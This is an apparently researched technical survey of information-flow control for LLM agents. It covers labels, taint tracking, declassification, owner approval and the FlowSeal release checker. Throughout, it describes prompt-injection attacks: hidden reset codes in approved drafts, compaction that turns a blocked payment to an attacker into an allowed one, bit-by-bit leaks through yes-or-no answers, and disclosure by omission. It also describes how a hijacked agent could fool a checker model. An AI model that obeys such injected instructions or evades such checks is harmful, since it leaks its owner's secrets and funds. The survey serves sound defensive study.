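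The baseline also missed flows that FIDES's published rules would catch. After an agent reads a poisoned search result, FIDES labels everything the model writes as untrusted, so its integrity rule would block a consequential call whether or not the result had influenced that call. FIDES would also block harmless calls after the same search, which count as false alarms in TaintBench. NeuroTaint is better suited to distinguishing harmless calls from those the poisoned result influenced.

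This analysis can't replace the monitor because it runs after the agent has acted. If Alice's account number has already reached the attacker, an accurate report can help her find the email responsible and delete any memory it added, but it can't get the number back. Running the analysis before each call could block leaks, but it would rely on similarity scores and a language model's judgement, which an attacker could try to fool.

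### Finer labels

Other researchers have tried to make the labels more precise, so that a message about trains doesn't inherit the label of an unrelated email. The simplest approach is to find out which inputs the model used. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. The new response can take a less restrictive label because the discarded messages were not in the model's context.

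Generating the response again protects against mistakes in the estimate. If the estimate wrongly discards the message containing Alice's account number, the model can't copy the number because it no longer has that message. But the choice of which messages to keep may still depend on the discarded ones, so regenerating the response protects against copying better than against implicit flows.

A second approach measures influence in bits. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They consider what would happen if someone added small random changes U to the embeddings of one piece of text, and ask how much the model's next token Y would reveal about those changes. The mutual information I(U; Y) measures this, but is too hard to calculate for a large model. They estimate it with

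G(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM),

where τ is the variance of the random changes, I is the identity matrix and M is a matrix that records how strongly a small change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. If no change has any effect, M is zero and so is the estimate.

In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and a hiring agent obeys. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A monitor could treat this as a sign of attack, since an applicant's text shouldn't have more influence than the employer's criteria.

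Štorek and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that

I(U; Y) ≤ G(τ) + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the changes get smaller. The guarantee is therefore local, meaning that it concerns tiny changes around one particular prompt. Replacing account number 1111 with 2222 is not a tiny change, so a low score doesn't prove that the output would have been the same with another number.

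*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap matters. When a model is almost certain of its next word, small changes to the input barely shift the probabilities, even if the input caused that certainty. In the paper's simple mathematical example, the measured sensitivity is about 0.00000004, yet a larger change to the same input reverses the answer. Such certainty is common. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives had a combined probability of less than 1%.

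Removing an input to see whether the output changes can fail too. If Alice's account number appears twice in the context, removing either copy alone may change nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that the output depends on neither. An attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to repeat a secret before using it.

Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can't affect the output of a standard model unless later tokens attend to that input. But models attend at least a little to nearly everything, and an input that received almost no attention can still decide the answer. Because attention alone can't show that an input had no effect, Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input.

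It then sets a cutoff to limit how often it misses a true flow. The researchers take one true flow from each of n groups of programs and use the kth lowest score as the cutoff, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 1,000 groups and a miss rate of 1%, k is 10. If new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, a new true flow has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the cutoff.

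On calls to language models taken from 2,103 groups of open-source projects, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these calls had no effect on the output, so the removed labels made up 5% to 9% of all labels. Agents that read dozens of unrelated messages could benefit more. In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

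The 1% limit is an average over ordinary cases, so it may not hold against an attacker who knows how Sightline works. They could search for wording that makes a model use a secret while giving it unusually little attention. Even without an attacker, a 1% miss rate would mean about a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 true flows, if misses were independent. Sightline was also trained on examples that other language models had labeled by whether the output visibly reflected an input, and those models could overlook a secret hidden in the choice of synonyms.

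Of these methods, only labelling the whole context guarantees protection against explicit flows whatever the attacker writes. Finer labels could still help where mistakes are tolerable, for example in deciding which of Alice's messages she should check before they go out.

### Memory and compressed context

FIDES's rules label stored data when a tool writes to it, but a later session can recover the label only if the storage keeps it. If the agent saves Alice's account number to a plain text file on Monday, Tuesday's session has no record that only she may read it. A cautious system would treat any saved text without a label as both secret and untrusted.

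Labels can also disappear within a session during *compaction*, when an agent asks a model to summarise the earlier part of a conversation and continues from the summary. Many agents do this when a conversation gets too long for the model to read at once. Under FIDES's rules, the summary would take the join of the labels on everything it covers. If it covered the attacker's email and Alice's account number, the whole summary would be untrusted and readable only by Alice.

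Many agents present the summary of a compacted conversation as if the user had written it. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agent inserted the summary as a user message every time. A label system that treated all user messages as trusted and public would remove the labels from both the attacker's text and the secret.

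Fei and colleagues studied Progent and did not test label systems. Progent reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted actions before the agent starts. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a bank transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't call for one. When the conversation is later compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as the user's request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

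The attack also works without an injected instruction. In another test, the user had said which account should receive the rent, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one. After compaction, the new policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The policy never allowed this payment when Progent worked from the user's own words. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which avoids the problem, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks. The researchers therefore had Progent write a new policy for each request, which raised completion to 68%.

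Better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p be the probability that a system approves an account number from a genuine notice, and q the probability that it approves one from a forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove that if the system receives only text, with no record of who wrote it, then p − q is at most the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of text. This is the largest difference in probability that any test could find between them. If the forgery looks exactly like a genuine notice, the distance is zero, and the system approves both equally often. Leaving account numbers out of summaries still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes, because a policy written without a recipient may permit payment to anyone.

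The solution preserves the record of who wrote what. Trusted software attaches an authentication code to each of the user's messages when it arrives, and copies the messages unchanged each time the agent's history is compacted into a summary. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent receives only the authenticated messages, complete and in their original order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, Progent permits no actions. With this protection, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 AgentDojo episodes that included attacks.

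A label system could use the same method to decide which text should be labeled as a user message. The method would preserve what Alice said but wouldn't supply details she left out. If she asks the agent to pay the account listed in the landlord's notice, her authenticated words don't identify the account, so the system needs a way to check that the notice came from the landlord.

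## Declassification and owner approval

Suppose Bob emails Alice to ask whether she is free at 3 pm on Tuesday. Her agent can find the answer in her calendar, but owner-only output lets it tell only Alice, who then has to reply to Bob herself. Reader labels don't help, because even a "yes" inherits the calendar's label, {Alice}, so the monitor blocks the agent from sending it to Bob.

No monitor, however clever, can let the agent answer Bob correctly and keep noninterference, because the correct answer is "yes" for some calendars and "no" for others, so what Bob sees has to depend on the calendar. An agent that answers meeting requests or books flights therefore needs *declassification*, the deliberate release of some secret data. It is hard to allow the releases Alice wants without also allowing the ones an attacker wants.

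### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify research on the subject by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when it can happen. For Alice's calendar, the answers might be:

- What: whether she is free at the requested time, but not the titles of her appointments.
- Who: Alice, or a rule that she set in advance.
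- Where: only through the reply tool, and only to the address that sent the request.
- When: only after someone asks for a meeting, and once per request.

A rule that restricts one aspect of a release well can leave the others unrestricted. If Alice restricts only where the release happens, a hijacked model can put her account number in the reply. A stranger can still learn her routine by asking about every hour of every day if she restricts only what the release contains.

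One of the main concerns Sabelfeld and Sands describe is that an attacker could compromise the release mechanism and extract more than the designers intended. In an agent, that mechanism often includes the language model, which an attacker's email may control.

### When the attacker steers the release

Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification* in 2001. Dongol summarises it as forbidding the attacker to steer what the system releases. With V(s, m) again standing for the attacker's view when the secret is s and the email is m, one way to write the condition is

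if V(s, m) = V(s′, m), then V(s, m′) = V(s′, m′)

for every pair of secrets and every pair of emails. In other words, if one email doesn't let the attacker tell two secrets apart, no other email does either. An agent that published Alice's free hours every morning would satisfy this, because it would reveal the same facts whatever anyone had sent her.

The agent that answers meeting requests fails robust declassification even if its model ignores every injected instruction. It sends Alice's free hours in reply to a meeting request but doesn't reply to an advertisement, so an attacker controls whether the hours are revealed by choosing which email to send. As Dongol notes, the agent satisfies the condition only if the developer endorses the test for whether an email is a meeting request, even though the result depends on the attacker's text.

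The integrity rule in FIDES, which allows consequential tool calls only when they are based on trusted data, has a similar effect. Costa and colleagues explain that enforcing this rule without the reader rule gives a form of robust declassification, because any release to an unauthorised reader must then come from a trusted context and is presumably intentional. Alice could have her agent send Bob her account number before it opened a stranger's email, but not afterwards. The rule doesn't help with meeting requests, because the agent has to read them before it can answer.

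Even though Alice is trusted, having her approve each reply may not prevent a leak. If a hijacked model wrote the draft, the attacker may have chosen its contents. Suppose the attacker's email asks for a meeting and also tells the model to include the reset code for Alice's email account, described as a booking reference. The draft says, "I'm free at 3 pm. Booking reference: 481920." Alice approves it. She authorized the release, but it isn't robust, because the attacker chose which data it contained. A different email could have put her account number there instead.

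A safer design keeps the model from writing the reply. A quarantined model could extract the requested date and time in a fixed format. Ordinary code would then check the calendar and send either "Alice is free at that time" or "Alice is busy at that time". The attacker could still choose which hour to ask about, but couldn't otherwise change the reply. When the model writes freely, the only protection is Alice's review, and she can't see data hidden in invisible characters or in the choice of synonyms.

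### Relative security

Robust declassification rejects a useful agent because it responds to its input. Dongol's PlanTERS framework instead isolates the information that a prompt injection reveals beyond what the task already gives away. As in the fence theorem, it does this by comparing the agent with an obedient one that runs the same plan under the same monitor.

Let W(s, m) be the attacker's view of the obedient agent. The real agent has *relative security* if, whenever some email m gives

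V(s, m) ≠ V(s′, m),

there is also some email n that gives

W(s, n) ≠ W(s′, n).

The two emails can differ because the attacker can send either one. An injection therefore counts as a leak only if it lets the attacker distinguish two secrets that they could not distinguish through the task itself, whatever email they sent.

In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email doesn't request one, but it contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model follows it. Different calendars produce different messages, so the attacker learns something. But the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking the agent for a meeting, so the agent satisfies relative security. Alice might still object, because the agent sent her calendar to someone who hadn't met her condition.

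In the second example, Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private reset code from another task, and the injected instruction is to include the code in its reply. In two runs with the same calendar but different codes, the hijacked agent sends different messages, while the obedient agent sends the same message in both, whatever the email says. The leak comes from the injection alone, so the hijacked agent does not satisfy relative security.

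Dongol's proof for Meeting Reply covers only the one injected instruction. An agent that holds other secrets can pass with one instruction and fail with another, as Reset Code illustrates. A developer who wants a result that holds for every injection needs a stronger argument, such as the fence theorem.

### Leaks that relative security accepts

Relative security compares which secrets the attacker can tell apart, and ignores how much work that takes. For example, an agent might let a caller guess Alice's four-digit PIN and answer "right" or "wrong". The attacker could then distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them. An injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN therefore reveals no new distinction and doesn't violate relative security, even though the attacker learns from one email what might otherwise have taken 9,999 guesses.

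Declassification researchers call this kind of problem *occlusion*, in which a permitted release masks an unpermitted one. Dongol's stricter version, *uniform* relative security, prevents it here. Whoever makes the comparison must choose the email the obedient agent receives based only on the attacker's email, without knowing the secrets. If that email contains the guess 1234, the obedient agent answers "wrong" whether the PIN is 5678 or 9012. The hijacked agent sends a different PIN in each case, so it fails the stricter test.

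Even the uniform version inherits any mistakes in the plan. If a planner decides to send Alice's full calendar when her free hours would be enough, the obedient agent also reveals her hospital appointment, so the comparison shows no difference.

Removing a tool can also change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection leaks the same secret through a web request. This counts as secure under relative security, because the obedient agent already reveals the secret. If the developer removes the tool that the plan uses to send it, the obedient agent reveals nothing, and the web request counts as a leak. Alice is no worse off than before. The verdict changes because the obedient agent she is compared against now reveals less.

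### Writing a release policy by hand

The older approach is to list what the agent may release. One definition, *delimited release*, treats everything else as secret. If Alice's policy for meeting requests lists only her calendar, delimited release gives the same results as relative security on Dongol's two examples. The other definitions reject Meeting Reply, although robust declassification can accept it after endorsement.

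| Definition | What the developer specifies | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing may be released | Rejects | Rejects |
| Delimited release | A list of what may go out | Accepts, if the list includes the calendar | Rejects, unless the list is too broad |
| Robust declassification | The permitted releases and any endorsements | Rejects, unless the developer endorses the test for a request | Rejects |
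| Relative security | Nothing beyond the plan | Accepts | Rejects |

A written policy takes more effort because someone has to write one for each task, and a careless one may allow the reset code to leak. Relative security avoids this by using the task's own behaviour as the policy. But a written policy can catch a plan that discloses too much, which a comparison with the obedient agent would miss. The two approaches work well together because a developer can first check that the plan reveals no more than the policy allows, then check that injection adds nothing to what the plan reveals.

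The ordinary agent loop has no fixed plan to compare against, so a written policy or Alice's approval has to determine what the agent may release.

### Approving a tool or an exact message

Many products ask the owner for permission to use a tool. Dongol compares this with permission to send one exact message. In both versions, the agent reads an email, receives a reply approved by the owner, Alice, and then sends that reply. The agent also holds a secret, and no step in the plan sends it. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the secret, and the model follows it just after Alice gives her approval.

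| Step | Alice approves the tool | Alice approves the exact message |
|---|---|---|
| Alice approves "Free at 3 pm" | The monitor will allow the next message, whatever it contains | The monitor will allow one message with this text |
| The model tries to send the secret | The monitor allows it, which uses up the approval | The monitor refuses, and the approval remains |
| The plan sends Alice's reply | The monitor refuses | The monitor allows it |

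Approving the tool gives the attacker the secret, and Alice's own reply never goes out. A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness. If the agent may send one message per run, an injected instruction can make it send the reset code. The limit works in Dongol's other example, where the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email and has no messages left when it reads the injection.

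Approving an exact message gives much stronger protection. Dongol proves that for every injection that asks the agent to send messages, the attacker receives only the replies Alice approved, in the order she approved them. The proof assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions. In practice, the approval has to cover the recipient and any attachments as well as the text, or a hijacked model could send an approved message to the wrong person.

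This version can still leak through timing, because the message goes out one step early if the secret equals the approved text. The leak is small, because it reveals only whether the secret matches the whole of a message that Alice was going to send anyway. Holding approved messages until a fixed time would hide the timing difference.

A more serious problem is that Dongol treats the approved reply as a trusted input, meaning one the attacker can't write. This assumption holds if Alice types the reply herself. If she clicks "approve" under a draft from a hijacked model, the monitor sends the exact text she approved, including the false booking reference. Exact approval ensures that the agent sends what Alice saw, so its value depends on how carefully she checks the draft.

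### How carefully people review requests

The best recent evidence on owner approval comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than an email assistant would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or by turning off permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations.

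Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless.

The software vendor Hyrax reports that people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its rate stayed flat as sessions went on, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise.

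Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because people let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often might therefore raise the share they catch from 5% to 17%, which would still be poor protection. Alice could do better than these testers, since a two-line email may be easier to judge than a shell command. But nobody in the test had to spot a reset code in an otherwise sensible draft, which might be harder than judging a shell command.

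Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts with little attention. Users may have rejected some of those plans just because they preferred another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that Alice might pay more attention to one complete message than to a series of small technical requests.

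Anthropic concluded that automated review should replace manual review as the default for most individual and team plans. An 89% detection rate is still a weak guarantee of confidentiality. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. An attacker who studied the classifier might succeed more often.

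Attackers can also make an approval request misleading. Costa and colleagues warn that confirmation prompts are vulnerable to social engineering and fatigue, though they don't measure either. If the model writes the description of what Alice is approving, a hijacked model can label a leak "calendar confirmation". A request can also omit key details. Copilot Cowork's task record, for example, listed a message without showing its malicious content. Trusted code should therefore build the request from the actual tool call and show the full text, the recipient and any attachments.

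### Asking less often

If Alice sees only the requests that need a decision, she has more time for each one. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks the owner only when labels show that a call might break a confidentiality or integrity rule.

Before each step, a *screener* estimates which parts of the agent's history matter for the next call. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores. The system combines the labels of the relevant parts and hides from the model anything with a more restrictive label than the combined one. If the model then proposes a call that the combined label doesn't permit, the system asks the owner to approve it.

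Suppose Alice's history contains her account number and a public train timetable, and she asks the agent to send Bob a departure time. A good screener picks only the timetable, so the system hides the account number and sends the message without asking Alice for approval. If the screener wrongly leaves out something the task needs, the model works without it, which usually leads to a failed task or an unnecessary question.

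Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flight bookings and shopping, and decided for each one whether the agent ought to ask. They compared four approaches:

| Approach | Asked when it didn't need to | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 29.7% | 0% |
| Never ask, and hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
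| RTBAS with an attention-based screener | 16.2% | 10.8% |

These percentages correspond to small numbers of tasks. The better screener reduced unnecessary approval requests from 11 to three but missed four necessary ones. When RTBAS does not request approval, it hides the private data from the model, so the main harm from those four failures was unfinished tasks. Even when the owner refused every request, RTBAS completed 40% or 43% of the tasks, depending on the screener, while a system that always requests approval could complete none.

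The experiment had no human participants, so it measures how many requests an owner would see, but not whether owners would read them more carefully if there were fewer. The separate test with prompt injections, on AgentDojo, also had no owner, so RTBAS skipped every call it would have asked about. It stopped all the attacks that broke its rules, but it completed only 22% or 33% of the Slack tasks when there was no attack. Many of those tasks involve reading web pages and acting on them. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without confirmation, so the owner would have to decide in the cases where an attacker is most likely to be involved.

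### Exceptions for small values

Some systems reduce the need for approval by letting through values that can carry very little information. FIDES includes each value's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from a stranger's email but refuse a sentence from it.

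FIDES uses these types for two kinds of exception. Endorsement lets a small untrusted value affect a trusted action, such as which category the agent assigns to an email. Declassification lets a small secret value out, such as whether Alice is free at 3 pm. In either case, a value from a list of n options carries at most log₂ n bits.

Garby and colleagues prove that in LLMbda, endorsing untrusted data can't by itself cause a secret to leak, whatever the attacker writes. They also describe two restrictions on endorsement. One accepts only values from a fixed list. The other marks each endorsed value so that it can't be endorsed again, which stops an attacker from using one endorsement to obtain another. They haven't yet proved a limit on the total flow through repeated small endorsements.

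The small-value exception doesn't suit every task. Garby and colleagues point out that their banking agent most needs to endorse account numbers and payment amounts, which are far too varied for a short list. They also observe that FIDES's evaluation didn't use the exception, so its benchmark results don't show how well the exception works.

For secrets, one bit per release is a low limit only if releases are rare. Suppose a hijacked agent may send any stranger a yes-or-no answer. An attacker who wants Alice's account number can first ask whether it is at least 50,000,000, then halve the remaining range with each new email. If the attacker sends ten emails a day, the answers add up quickly:

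| Secret | Possible values | Yes-or-no answers needed | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice has a particular illness | 2 | 1 | 1 day |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 14 | 2 days |
| Eight-digit account number | 100 million | 27 | 3 days |
| 128-bit encryption key | 2¹²⁸ | 128 | 13 days |

The amount leaked depends on the question as well as the size of the answer. If all PINs are equally likely, a yes-or-no answer to whether the PIN is 1234 reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, while a yes-or-no answer to whether it is below 5000 reveals a full bit. An agent therefore leaks much less if its developer fixes the question in trusted code than if the developer limits only the answer's format and lets the attacker's email influence what the agent asks.

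Even an approved question can reveal a lot if asked repeatedly. If strangers may ask whether Alice is free in any half-hour slot, 80 answers reveal her whole 40-hour working week. A useful limit would count all answers about the same secret, across sessions and recipients, because an attacker can write from many addresses and a limit of one answer per session would reset with each new email.

### Checking each release with FlowSeal

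Free text needs another kind of check, since nobody can list every acceptable reply in advance. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, which has a language model judge each release. The researchers designed it for agents that deal with people who seek private information through ordinary-looking requests, without prompt injection.

In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to find out what it is. The researchers first tested a prompt that tells the agent to verify who is asking, request Mark's consent and wait for his reply. They found three ways around it, because the agent followed this procedure only when it recognised a request for information:

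- Emily shares a document with a blank section for Jane's notes, and the agent fills in Mark's diagnosis as part of the work.
- Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The statements that remain are the true ones.
- Emily's email tells the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

The second attack, disclosure by omission, is another implicit flow. The agent writes nothing private, so a filter that checks outgoing text for secrets finds none. If Emily lists 16 possible diagnoses and the agent deletes all but the correct one, the remaining entry gives her up to four bits of information.

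A strict owner-only rule that covered shared documents would block all three attacks, because each depends on the agent changing something Emily can read. The attacks become a problem once the agent is allowed to write to other people.

FlowSeal puts its main check in code outside the agent. The code intercepts every tool call and records which protected records the agent has read. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed output to a separate language model, which returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". That model doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily can't persuade it by explaining why she needs the text unless her explanation is in the output. The agent can also ask the data's owner to authorise a release.

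Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked:

| Attack | With the consent prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Disclosure by omission | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between email and a document | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack leaked 34.7% of items against PrivacyChecker, a defence that advises the agent but can't block it, and none against FlowSeal.

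On ordinary tasks that didn't require private data, agents with FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less than agents with the best alternative, a simpler consent prompt (75.9%). Agents with the more elaborate prompt in the table succeeded only 44.7% of the time.

FlowSeal hinders agents much more when the right action is to share something. In another test, where the data's owner would agree if asked, agents with FlowSeal completed the authorised disclosure in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agents asking for consent less often. Alice's meeting replies resemble these tasks more than the ones that need no private data, so the drop from 75.9% to 72.4% understates how much FlowSeal might hinder her agent.

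FlowSeal's protection also depends heavily on the model that checks releases. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that approved everything, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of items. With a rule that blocked everything, the leak rate was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. Under the confidentiality theorem, protected data reaches an unauthorised recipient only if the checker mistakenly answers "SAFE".

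Shim and colleagues found that the checker can miss sensitive values that the agent has rephrased or put inside longer sentences. They also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, so its low leak rates don't measure how it would handle the attacker's email to Alice. A hijacked agent could try many phrasings of her account number until the checker accepted one. It could also include instructions for the checker in its output, which the checker, also a language model, has to read to judge.
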